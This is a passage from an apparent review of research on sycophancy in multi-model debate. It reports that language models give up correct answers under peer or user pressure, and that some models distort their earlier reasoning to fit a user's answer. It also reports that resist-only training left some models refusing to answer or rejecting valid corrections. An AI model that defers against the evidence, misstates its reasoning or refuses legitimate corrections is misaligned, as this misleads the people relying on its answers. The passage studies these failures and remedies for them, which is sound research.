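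Sycophancy is also hard to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it is difficult to distinguish from related behaviour. In a debate, one such behaviour is treating a peer's answer as evidence. Expert teams compromised, and the correctness payoff failed to prevent flips. Both findings are consistent with a learned habit of agreement, but neither shows where the habit comes from. A more direct test is to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

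### Base models yield too

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, made this comparison and concluded that RLHF was not the main cause. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They chose 400 MMLU questions on history, government and philosophy for which the model gave the correct answer a probability above 80%. Before answering, Llama read arguments from three other small models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, for a wrong option that the researchers had picked.

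The researchers based most of their percentages on Llama's internal state rather than its written answers. They recorded the state at layer 25 of 32 and counted a yield when it was closer to the typical state for the wrong letter than for the correct one. When they named the three models in the prompt and added that all three agreed, Llama yielded on 75.75% of questions. When they had asked the peers for deliberately weak reasoning, it yielded on 30.25%.

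Removing the peers' names allowed the researchers to test the statement of consensus separately. These are the yields in per cent:

| Peers' reasoning | No statement of consensus | Statement of consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 35.75 | 81.00 |
| Weak | 10.25 | 45.50 |

Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the effect mainly to asserted consensus. Asserting consensus added 45 points when the reasoning was strong and 35 when it was weak. Better reasoning also added 26 to 36 points, so the arguments mattered too.

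A single correct peer removed most of the effect. When one of the three named peers argued for the right answer, the yield fell from 75.75% to 5.25%, and it was 13.25% when that peer gave no reasons. With four peers, the yield was 80.25% when all were wrong and 12.75% when one was correct. Part of the drop may come from losing the claim of unanimity, since three wrong, unnamed peers produced a yield of only 35.75% without a statement of consensus.

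A sensible reasoner would show some of this pattern. Suppose each peer is right 70% of the time on four-option questions and errs independently. Under the voting weights described earlier, each peer's answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 7. Three agreeing peers multiply them by 343, enough to overturn an answer held with 99% confidence. If two peers choose the same wrong option and one chooses the right one, the odds of the wrong option against the right one rise only sevenfold, and a model that starts 80% confident in the right answer should keep it. Llama had no way of knowing that the researchers had assigned the peers' answers, but it could and did give less weight to the weak arguments.

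The peers were also about the same size as Llama and were not selected for being weaker. The experiment therefore measures susceptibility to a group of similar models rather than to a single weaker opponent in a debate.

### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

The comparison covered four model families under three conditions: named peers, unnamed peers with a statement of consensus, and the same material presented as the model's own earlier replies. On questions that both versions of a model answered confidently, the base model yielded at least as often as the instruction-tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The table shows how often, in per cent, each version yielded on all the questions it answered confidently, with the base model first.

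| Family | Named peers | Unnamed peers | Model's own earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 / 75.8 | 90.6 / 81.0 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 / 87.2 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 96.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5 / 15.2 | 50.0 / 24.5 | 56.9 / 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 / 8.3 | 7.6 / 10.7 | 92.1 / 43.2 |

The base model is ahead in only 8 of the 12 cells in this table because each version was tested on its own set of questions. The two Qwen exceptions disappear when both versions are tested on the same questions, and the two Qwen versions tie at 4.8% with named peers.

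The named-peer condition is the closest of the three to an ordinary debate, and its results differ sharply between model families. Instruction tuning made almost no difference for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's yield was about 41 points lower after tuning and Mistral's was 29 points higher. The count of 10 out of 12 doesn't show this variation, because a tie and a large drop count the same.

The base models deferred without any RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for the effect. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that training amplifies a tendency the base model already has. Training could still have made Mistral more deferential to peers.

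The tuned Llama yielded least when the peers' answers appeared in a user's message, at 75.75%, compared with 97.75% when they appeared as its own earlier replies and 98% when they appeared as the output of a software tool. If it yielded mainly because it had learned to please users, it should have yielded most when the answers came from a user. Training may also teach models to rely on tools and to stay consistent with their earlier statements, so this result counts against user-pleasing in particular, not against every learned habit.

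### Where the peers' influence enters

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, or small piece of text. These numbers are the model's state at that layer, and the final layer's state determines what comes next. Activation patching replaces the state at a chosen layer to find where an effect arises. The researchers first ran Llama on a question by itself and saved its state at each layer. They then ran it with the peers' arguments, replaced the state at one layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If this restores the correct answer, the peers' influence had already entered the state by that layer.

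Across the 400 questions, the peers' arguments lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.76. Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this loss, because the arguments could still affect later layers and bring back the wrong answer. The replacement recovered 0.29 at layer 14, 0.67 at layer 16 and nearly all of the loss from layer 18 onwards. The influence therefore entered mainly in layers 14 to 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced it to attention within these layers, the part of a layer that carries information from one place in the text to another. They found that the influence entered at the same layers in Mistral's tuned model.

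A dissenter affected these layers too. On 50 of the questions, the researchers took the state from a run with one correct peer and inserted it into a run with three wrong ones. At layers 14 to 18, this raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.60.

They also broke the state down into separate features, such as one that responds to humanities questions. Restoring features that the peers' arguments had weakened reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 points, while resetting features the arguments had strengthened reduced it by only 2.3. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that peer pressure suppresses a model's ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a special circuit for agreement. But restoring the weakened features raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 2 points, so it did not recover much of the reasoning behind that answer.

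In a separate analysis, the wrong answer overtook the correct one at nearly the same layers in base and tuned models. This suggests that tuned models inherit the mechanism from their base models. It doesn't show whether the models are weighing a peer's answer as evidence, deferring to it or simply copying its letter, because all three would require attention.

### Deferring or continuing a pattern

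If three speakers in a text answer A and a summary of their agreement follows, the next answer is likely to be A whether or not A is true. A base model that writes A may therefore be imitating such texts rather than deferring to the other speakers.

The test made imitation especially easy. Kumarappan and Mujoo started the model's reply with a phrase introducing the correct answer, so the model had to write a letter next. When the only pressure was a plain statement that the wrong option was correct, with no mention of peers, the yield was 64%. When the model was instead told that three models agreed on that option, but not shown their responses, the yield was 30.25%. The plain statement used almost the same words as the opening of the reply, so the model may have been completing a repeated phrase.

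Without the prepared opening, the effect was smaller and harder to measure. The researchers had to refit their measure of yielding for this version. With 400 questions to fit it, the yield under four wrong peers was 68%. With 2,000, it was 49.25%, but the measure also gave a yield of 38.5% when all four peers were right and there was no wrong answer to yield to. Kumarappan and Mujoo prefer the smaller set, arguing that the larger one was too unlike the test questions. Either way, the experiment is much better evidence of which letter a model picks when forced to choose one than of what it would write if it could reason first.

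Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the effect of someone endorsing an answer from the effect of merely seeing its letter. They compared 13 models from five open families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training. Before each multiple-choice question, they inserted a sentence in which someone, such as a professor, a stranger or the user, endorsed a wrong option. The control sentence only mentioned that option as one of those listed.

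Merely mentioning an option's letter moved models towards that option at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did, and sometimes just as much. A claim from a stranger known to be usually wrong moved base models about as much as a bare mention, which means that much of their apparent deference was a response to the letter. They gave more weight to a professor's claim or the user's own opinion. Training also rarely changed how the models ranked different sources, with 196 of 200 comparisons pointing the same way before and after. Base models had therefore already learned to give some sources more weight than others.

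### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues also explain why a base model can change its answer more often without being more deferential. They measure how far a model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one:

lead = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

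Suppose two models answer a four-option question correctly, one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.999, and each spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Their leads are 2.5 and 8.0. A push of 4 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the suggestion influences both equally.

Training after the base stage made leads about two to twenty times larger but changed accuracy only modestly on most question sets. As a result, tuned models often changed their answers less after a suggestion in the question, even where the push was at least as large as before. Larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct.

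The same problem affects Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison. Both versions of a model had to give the correct answer a probability above 80%, but the tuned version could have been well above that and the base version barely above it. Smaller leads for the correct answer may explain some of the cases where base models yielded more. Where both versions yielded equally, the tuned model may have been pushed harder.

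### Giving up a stated answer

The results were quite different when the models answered first and the user objected afterwards. Yao, Parihar and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by the size of their leads, then sent the same "Are you sure?" objection that had swayed assistants in 2023. Base models abandoned no more than 20% of the answers in almost every group, but most of the released models abandoned over half of the answers with the smallest leads and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest.

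Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When the user replied to a correct answer by saying they thought another option was right, the tuned models switched to that option in 61–100% of cases. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12–52% of their answers. In several of these models, a large lead for the correct answer did almost nothing to prevent the switch. OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gave up all of its most firmly held answers at each tuned stage, while the tuned Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

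The deference appeared before preference training began. In Tülu 3, a family built on Llama-3.1's base model, the version with only supervised fine-tuning yielded most often to the bare objection, and preference training then lowered the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at each stage. Human feedback is therefore not the only possible source. The example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to accept corrections, particularly if the users who object in them are usually right.

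Training can thus reduce one form of deference while increasing another. It widens the gap between a model's preferred answer and the alternatives, which makes a claim in the question less likely to change its answer, but it also teaches the model to apologise and revise when someone objects to its reply. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, rewards favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when the user only suggested one.

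Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found differences inside models when they studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs were so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the mode just 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal states separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The modes responded most strongly to different inputs, so part of the separation may reflect differences between the situations rather than between ways of deferring.

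A peer debate resembles the objection test more than the experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo, because the model states its own answer before it reads anyone else's. That makes training a more plausible reason for models to yield wrongly in debate than the comparison with base models suggests. But in the objection test, the objections came from a user and gave no reasons, and the models could reply only with a single letter. In a debate, a stronger model reads a weaker peer's reasoning and can usually work through the question again before it answers.

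## Does the stronger model fail to check its own answer?

In the party-venue problem, the strong model could have checked its answer by substituting 10 into both price formulas, which each give $250. After doing this, a model can reject the weaker model's objection without finding the error in it. Without such a check, it can only go by which argument sounds better. This may be one reason flip rates are lower in mathematics than in law or ethics.

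The debate prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) instructs each model to check its own answer by redoing the key steps before reading its peers' answers, and then to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific number, formula or fact that is wrong. But each model receives the whole prompt at once, so its peers' answers can still influence the steps it redoes.

A strong model that yields wrongly may be unable to check its answer. It may also be able to check but not do so, or it may check, find that it was right and defer anyway. Each explanation predicts something different:

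| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| It can't check | It can't tell which answer is right even in a neutral comparison or with more room to reason |
| It can check but doesn't | It does better in a neutral comparison, or when something prompts it to redo the work |
| It checks and defers | It reaches the right answer again after the objection, then gives the other one |

The copy of Llama-3.1-8B that diagnosed a lactase shortage twice, then adopted its peer's diagnosis, checked its answer and still deferred. A single case doesn't show how common this is.

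### Reviewing an answer without help

The best-known evidence that models can't check their answers comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, up to twice, with no outside feedback. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After two reviews | CommonSenseQA, first answer | After two reviews |
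|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every case, although GPT-4-Turbo's losses were only two or three questions out of 200. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. With three different prompts, Llama-2 scored 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0% on GSM8K after one review.

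In another version, the researchers used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right, so the models revised only their errors. GPT-4 then rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, fixing almost half of its mistakes, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Both models could fix some wrong answers when the answer key identified them. The gains on CommonSenseQA are less impressive because its questions have five options. Guessing among the remaining four would fix half of the errors in two attempts, and GPT-3.5 fixed 57%.

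A peer's objection in a debate is also a warning that a model's answer may be wrong, but when the peer is weaker, the warning is usually false. In the earlier example of models with 90% and 60% accuracy, the strong model was right in six of every seven disputes where only one of them was right. A model that can correct errors but can't find them will therefore do badly if it treats every objection as a reason to revise.

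Later results are more favourable to unaided review. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports that self-correction can improve accuracy on commonsense, mathematics and programming tasks, though its benchmark also covers methods that use outside help or extra training. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o copies that reconsidered alone corrected 727 wrong answers but also replaced 452 right ones with wrong ones. Their accuracy on the questions where the copies had disagreed rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. Some of that rise may be chance, because a copy that missed a question it normally gets right would tend to answer correctly on any second attempt.

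Bertalanič and Fortuna found a larger benefit with small models. Before any revision, at least one of ten Qwen2.5-7B copies had the right answer to 39.7% of the difficult arithmetic problems. After the copies revised their answers twice without contact with each other, the figure was 70.3%, so they solved many problems that none of them had solved at first. The first prompt asked for at most about four lines of working, which may explain much of the improvement. Huang and colleagues had already argued that some reported gains from self-correction came from poor initial prompts.

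### Revising alone or in company

If a model can improve its answers alone, debate should at least preserve that improvement. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared working alone with debate on the same questions. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of a single first answer and of a vote among ten copies after two rounds of revision. Part of the gain over the first answer comes from voting, but the last two columns both include a vote, so they can be compared directly.

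| Questions | Model | Single first answer | Revising alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Hard arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Hard exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Hard exam questions | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Hard exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

Debate used two to three times as many tokens as revising alone and scored lower in all five rows, though neither of Llama's differences is statistically significant. On the exam questions, the copies of Qwen and Ministral could therefore improve their answers alone, but the group lost some of that improvement when they read one another's work. Much of Qwen's loss came from the vote, since its individual copies were only 2.3 points less accurate in debate than when they revised alone.

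The table omits Ministral's arithmetic results, which seemed to show the most dramatic collapse in debate, because many of the correct answers it appeared to abandon may have been cut off. The researchers limited each arithmetic reply to 350 tokens. When they tried the same limit on exam questions, Ministral wrote longer replies after seeing its peers' responses and ran out of space, which left 82.2% of its answers unreadable. They raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for exam questions but kept it at 350 for arithmetic. The 70.0% flip rate reported earlier is therefore poor evidence about either checking or deference.

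### The same two answers side by side

A model that can check answers should recognise the right one when it compares two answers in a neutral setting. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this with eight models from 2024 and 2025. They took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets and kept the cases where two models gave different answers and one was right. They presented the disagreement to one of the models in two ways. In the conversation, a user replied to the model's answer with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the neutral comparison, the model received the question and both answers in a single message and was asked to choose the more accurate answer.

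The table shows how often each model gave up a right answer for the challenger's wrong one and how often it accepted a valid correction, both as percentages.

| Model | Right answer given up: conversation | Right answer given up: side by side | Correction accepted: conversation | Correction accepted: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
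| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |

Seven of the eight models gave up fewer right answers in the side-by-side comparison than in conversation, but they also accepted fewer corrections. Kim and Khashabi subtract the rate of wrongful changes from the rate of corrections to measure how well a model distinguishes between the two. The average gap was 21.1 points in conversation and 24.6 points side by side.

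Nearly all of that improvement comes from two models. The gap grew from 11.3 to 26.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and from 22.4 to 35.8 for Llama-4-Scout. The average gap for the other six didn't change. Llama-3.3-70B could therefore tell right from wrong answers better than it did in conversation, as we would expect if it could check but didn't. GPT-4.1 mostly became less likely to change its answer. Even in the neutral comparison, it recognised the right answer in only 39.7% of the cases where it had been wrong, so its ability to check was limited too on these disputed questions.

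A strong model still benefits from being less willing to change its answer. Suppose GPT-4.1's rates applied to the earlier hundred questions, where only the strong model is right on 36 and only the weak model is right on 6. The strong model would lose 8.5 right answers and gain 2.9 in conversation, compared with losing 4.8 and gaining 2.4 side by side. This reduces the net loss from about 5.5 answers to 2.4, but the strong model would do better by ignoring its partner.

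### When only the wording changes

Kim and Khashabi also challenged the models without giving any reasoning, so the models had nothing new to check. One message gave only the letter of the challenger's answer and asked the model to consider it alongside its own earlier analysis. Another only stated what the answer should be.

| Model | Right answer given up: asked to weigh the letter | Right answer given up: told the answer | Correction accepted: asked to weigh the letter | Correction accepted: told the answer |
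|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0 | 69.5 | 13.2 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 46.6 | 21.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.5 | 97.5 | 64.7 | 97.8 |
| Average of all eight | 16.4 | 75.7 | 31.7 | 92.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 gave up 3.0% of its right answers when the message reminded it of its earlier analysis, and 69.5% when the message simply stated an answer. Its knowledge was the same both times, so an inability to check can't explain the difference. Llama-3.3-70B accepted right and wrong claims at nearly the same rate when told the answer, although it could partly tell them apart in the neutral comparison. One explanation is that the reminder led models to rely on their earlier analysis, while they took the plain statement as an instruction to agree.

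In the conversation logs, some models seem to have justified their change of answer rather than checked it. According to Kim and Khashabi, the models seldom apologised and instead distorted or discarded their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. But whether a model changed its answer was related to the quality of the reasoning on each side. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated that reasoning in 319 disputes on a 25-point scale. When a model had changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it had not, the model's own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. The two groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points.

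As in the earlier objection tests, these challenges came from a user, and several of the prompts asked only for a letter. A debating model may therefore have a better chance to notice that it was right.

### Answers that survive a second look

Hao and colleagues' design gives a rough estimate of how often models abandon answers they would otherwise keep. In 1,466 cases, a GPT-4o copy began with the right answer and kept it when it reconsidered alone. When the same copy saw its peers' answers instead, it switched to a wrong answer in 295 of those cases, or 20%. These copies had reached the right answer twice, so inability to reach it doesn't explain the switches. But a copy may repeat an answer without checking it, and its peers' disagreement may have been a reasonable cause for doubt.

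Peers' reasoning should help a model that checks it, because checking separates valid arguments from flawed ones. Hao and colleagues compared how often copies gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one with how often they corrected a wrong answer when at least one peer was right. The researchers adjusted the rates for the number of peers that supported each copy's first answer.

| What the copy saw | Right answers given up (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
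|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 32.1 | 40.4 |

The copies corrected errors at a higher rate than they gave up right answers, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. But adding the reasoning raised both rates by 7 to 8 points, so the copies switched more often without becoming more selective.

A further experiment held the wrong answer fixed and varied what a single peer sent with it. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o copies had tended to give up right answers. They told each model that its own previous answer had been the right one, then showed it the peer's message. These are the shares that adopted the wrong answer, in per cent:

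| Sent with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The choice of cases especially inflates GPT-4o's rates, so it's safer to compare the rows within each column. General text made GPT-4o yield more often than a bare claim did, although the text contained nothing to justify switching answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash yielded half as often, perhaps because it noticed that its peer had no real argument. All three yielded most to plausible reasoning about the question. DeepSeek therefore seems to catch an empty argument more reliably than a well-constructed error, though the plausible reasoning was also longer.

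A model might also find its own answer sound and still defer to a peer that seems to know more. Batra and colleagues cite 2026 studies in which models gave up correct reasoning in response to capable peers or users they took for experts. A model has less reason to defer to a weaker peer, but it can seldom tell from the debate prompt which peer is weaker. The activation experiments described earlier don't show how often models defer despite finding their own answers sound.

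### Confidence without a check

A model that can't redo the work could still fall back on its confidence in its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), the source of the comparison with an ideal observer described earlier, tested how well models do this. The researchers mainly used Google's Gemma-3-12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave each option, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. The model then read another model's choice, along with that model's stated accuracy, which was between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy.

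With two options, the ideal rule is simple. A model should keep its answer as long as its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. If it is 90% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, the odds in favour of its answer fall from 9 to 1 to

9 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6 to 1,

so it should still be about 86% confident.

Gemma switched answers far too easily when it couldn't see its earlier one. If the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma switched in more than half of cases unless its initial confidence was above 92%. The threshold was 77% when the adviser was right 50% of the time, even though advice no better than a coin toss should have made no difference. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

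A debating model can usually see its earlier answer. When advice contradicted Gemma's answer, Gemma changed it in 39.2% of cases if the answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden. Even with its answer visible, contrary advice had about twice the effect it should have had. But seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, even when the advice was neutral. These two errors largely cancelled out, leaving the model slightly overconfident overall. Gemma kept many answers because it could see that it had given them, which would preserve wrong answers as well as right ones.

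To find out whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it did with 100% accuracy. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it must have looked at the question again. It still left about a quarter of the planted errors in place, which is fairly direct evidence that the model can check an answer but sometimes doesn't.

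GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to contrary advice. The researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this because they had no access to its probabilities.

The confidence models state in words is less useful. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's exam-question debates, Qwen2.5-7B copies rated their confidence at 95 out of 100 on average, but only 60% of their answers were right. Copies with right answers rated themselves just 1.4 points higher than copies with wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points when they revised alone. This difference was smaller after debate than after revising alone for all three models on both question sets. In debate, each copy also saw its peers' ratings, with the most confident peer listed first. These ratings would give a stronger model very little reason to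 keep its answer.

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigned to each piece of text it wrote, differed only modestly between right and wrong first answers. The size of the largest group behind a wrong answer predicted wrongful yielding better than a copy's own confidence did.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence, measured by token probabilities, with the quality of their reasoning. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued how an essay should be scored, another criticised its case, and GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning of both. Confidence was a better guide to the quality of the first copy's reasoning (average correlation 0.34) than to the critic's (0.18). Given one seriously flawed response and one sound one, a test based on confidence would identify the flawed one 80% of the time for the first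 copy and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the pattern extends to ordinary debates, a model's confidence may be least informative when it is assessing an argument it did not write. Keramati and colleagues tried many measures of confidence, and these correlations are the strongest they found, so they are probably too high. The experiment also covered only essay scoring and did not record whether any answers changed.

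### More room to reason

If the stronger model can check its answer but doesn't, it should yield less when it reasons at length before replying. The earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues supports this, since the same target models adopted fewer wrong options with their reasoning modes on. Reasoning helped most when there was more text to examine, but it didn't remove the problem. The model that confused the origin of pandemic influenza with the way it spreads had reasoned at length before accepting its peer's mistake.

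A single model given more space to work can also outperform a debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave one copy of Qwen2.5-7B ten times the usual space and told it to verify its work. On the hard exam questions, it scored 6.0 points higher than ten copies in debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether models trained to reason at length would follow their peers as readily as the small models they tested.

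The 2023 result on self-correction may not apply to reasoning models. Huang and colleagues asked models to review answers they had already given, whereas a reasoning model can test and revise its steps before its peers see anything. It may gain little from being asked to look again because it has already caught the errors it can. It would also enter the debate with better reasons for its answer, but those reasons help only if it returns to them when a peer objects. Debate scripts often pass on only the final response, so a model may no longer have the working that led it to the right answer.

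## What reduces wrongful yielding without making models stubborn?

A test of any remedy has to measure both how often the model gives up right answers and how often it accepts valid corrections, since a model that never changes its answer would otherwise look perfect. The break-even rule combines the two rates. In the earlier example of models with 90% and 60% accuracy, only the strong model is right on 36 questions in a hundred and only the weak one on 6, so

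net gain = 6 × (share of corrections accepted) − 36 × (share of right answers given up)

A strong model that ignores its partner scores zero.

The remedies mentioned so far don't fully answer this question. The payoff prompt that Wynn and colleagues tried did not reduce wrongful changes of answer. Anonymised debate blocked a larger share of wrongful changes than of corrections, but the debaters were all copies of the same model. A single correct dissenter greatly reduced yielding to a wrong group, but an experimenter has to know the answer to supply one.

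### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on examples of when to hold an answer and when to change it. To produce the examples, they had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second usually copied the first. The models then alternated between persuading and responding. The persuader wrote several versions of its message, appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. The listener wrote one reply when told to be receptive and another when told to resist. Every version started its own branch of the conversation, which ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

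The researchers then scored each reply by where it led:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of the replies that directly follow it

Suppose a listener rejects a wrong answer and repeats the right one, and two more correct replies follow. The listener's reply scores 3. If the receptive version adopts the wrong answer and no later reply is correct, it scores 0. The two versions form a training pair, with the first preferred and the second rejected. When the listener starts out wrong and the persuader is right, the preferred reply is usually the one that gives in. Pairs that rewarded resistance were more common, so the researchers dropped some of them to balance the two kinds.

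In training, the model first learned to imitate the preferred replies. A method called direct preference optimisation then made each preferred reply more probable relative to its rejected alternative. For comparison, the researchers also trained some models only to resist and others only to accept.

In half of the test conversations, the model had a right answer and faced an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half it had a wrong answer and faced an argument for the right one. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers the model kept, followed by the percentage of corrections it accepted.

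| Model | No extra training | Accept only | Resist only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.3 / 65.6 | 20.9 / 62.6 | 64.7 / 22.4 | 53.0 / 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 / 59.2 | 27.6 / 57.4 | 54.7 / 19.4 | 61.7 / 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.5 / 61.5 | 41.7 / 66.2 | 50.7 / 13.7 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

After resist-only training, the two small models kept at least twice as many right answers but accepted only a third as many corrections. The 70B model didn't keep more right answers. Its results varied widely between training runs, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions. In one example, a resist-only model rejected the correction that Martin Peters had scored in the 1966 World Cup final and called the goal a German player's own goal, while the model with balanced training accepted the correction.

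A test of resistance alone would have favoured the wrong method, resist-only training. When an adversary argued for false claims, the 70B model adopted them 60.8% of the time without extra training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. The change in accuracy after an "Are you sure?" challenge is also misleading on its own. The resist-only model lost just 0.4 points, but it was only 43.9% accurate before the challenge. The balanced model went from 73.2% to 73.4%, while the original model fell from 73.1% to 40.1%.

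By the formula above, the original 70B model would lose 12.7 correct answers per hundred questions by debating the weak model, and the balanced one would lose 2.9, so even the balanced model would do better to ignore the weak one. These figures may overstate the losses. The test conversations were generated by the same process as the training data, so the 70B model was continuing conversations between smaller models, and it may defend answers it reached itself more firmly.

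### Who answers first

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the 70B model in discussions with an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, so this remedy has direct evidence from unequal models. The two models answered 1,000 trivia questions separately, then discussed them until they agreed or reached four turns.

Without extra training, the 70B model raised the 8B model to its own level when the 8B model went first, but the 8B model pulled it down when the order was reversed. The pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower with the 70B model first, which is most of the difference between the two models' solo scores.

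Putting the weaker model first gives it the first opportunity to yield. Both models have already answered when the discussion begins, so the model that goes first is the first to respond to its partner's answer. If it yields, the two agree and the discussion ends before the other model has to reconsider. In peer debate, all the models usually revise at the same time, so this problem doesn't arise.

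Balanced training of the 70B model raised the pair's average accuracy across both speaking orders from 71.7% to about 74%. The 70B model still scored 2.1 points lower when it went first than when it worked alone. The version trained only to resist did badly in both orders because it was less accurate than its 8B partner and disagreed with everything.

Balanced training also helped on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that take several steps to answer. After discussion, the original pair averaged 78.5% with the 8B model first and 73.2% with the 70B model first. The trained pair averaged 77.7% and 78.5%. The original pair in its better order did as well as the trained pair in either order, so a developer who knows which model is stronger could get the same result without training by putting the weaker model first. Both 78.5% scores are about 4 points above the 70B model's solo accuracy,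 but without a control in which that model reconsidered alone, we can't tell how much of the gain came from its partner.

To find out what the training had taught, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when a trained Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either message sounded made no significant difference. The trained model therefore seems to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one, as it might in a neutral side-by-side comparison.

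### Voting without discussion

Models that vote without seeing one another's answers can't yield wrongly, but they can't correct one another either, so any benefit must come from combining the answers. Choi, Zhu and Li, who also ran the anonymised debates described earlier, compared voting with debate in *Debate or Vote* (2025), using five copies of a model and seven question sets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with every copy in the debates reading all the others' answers.

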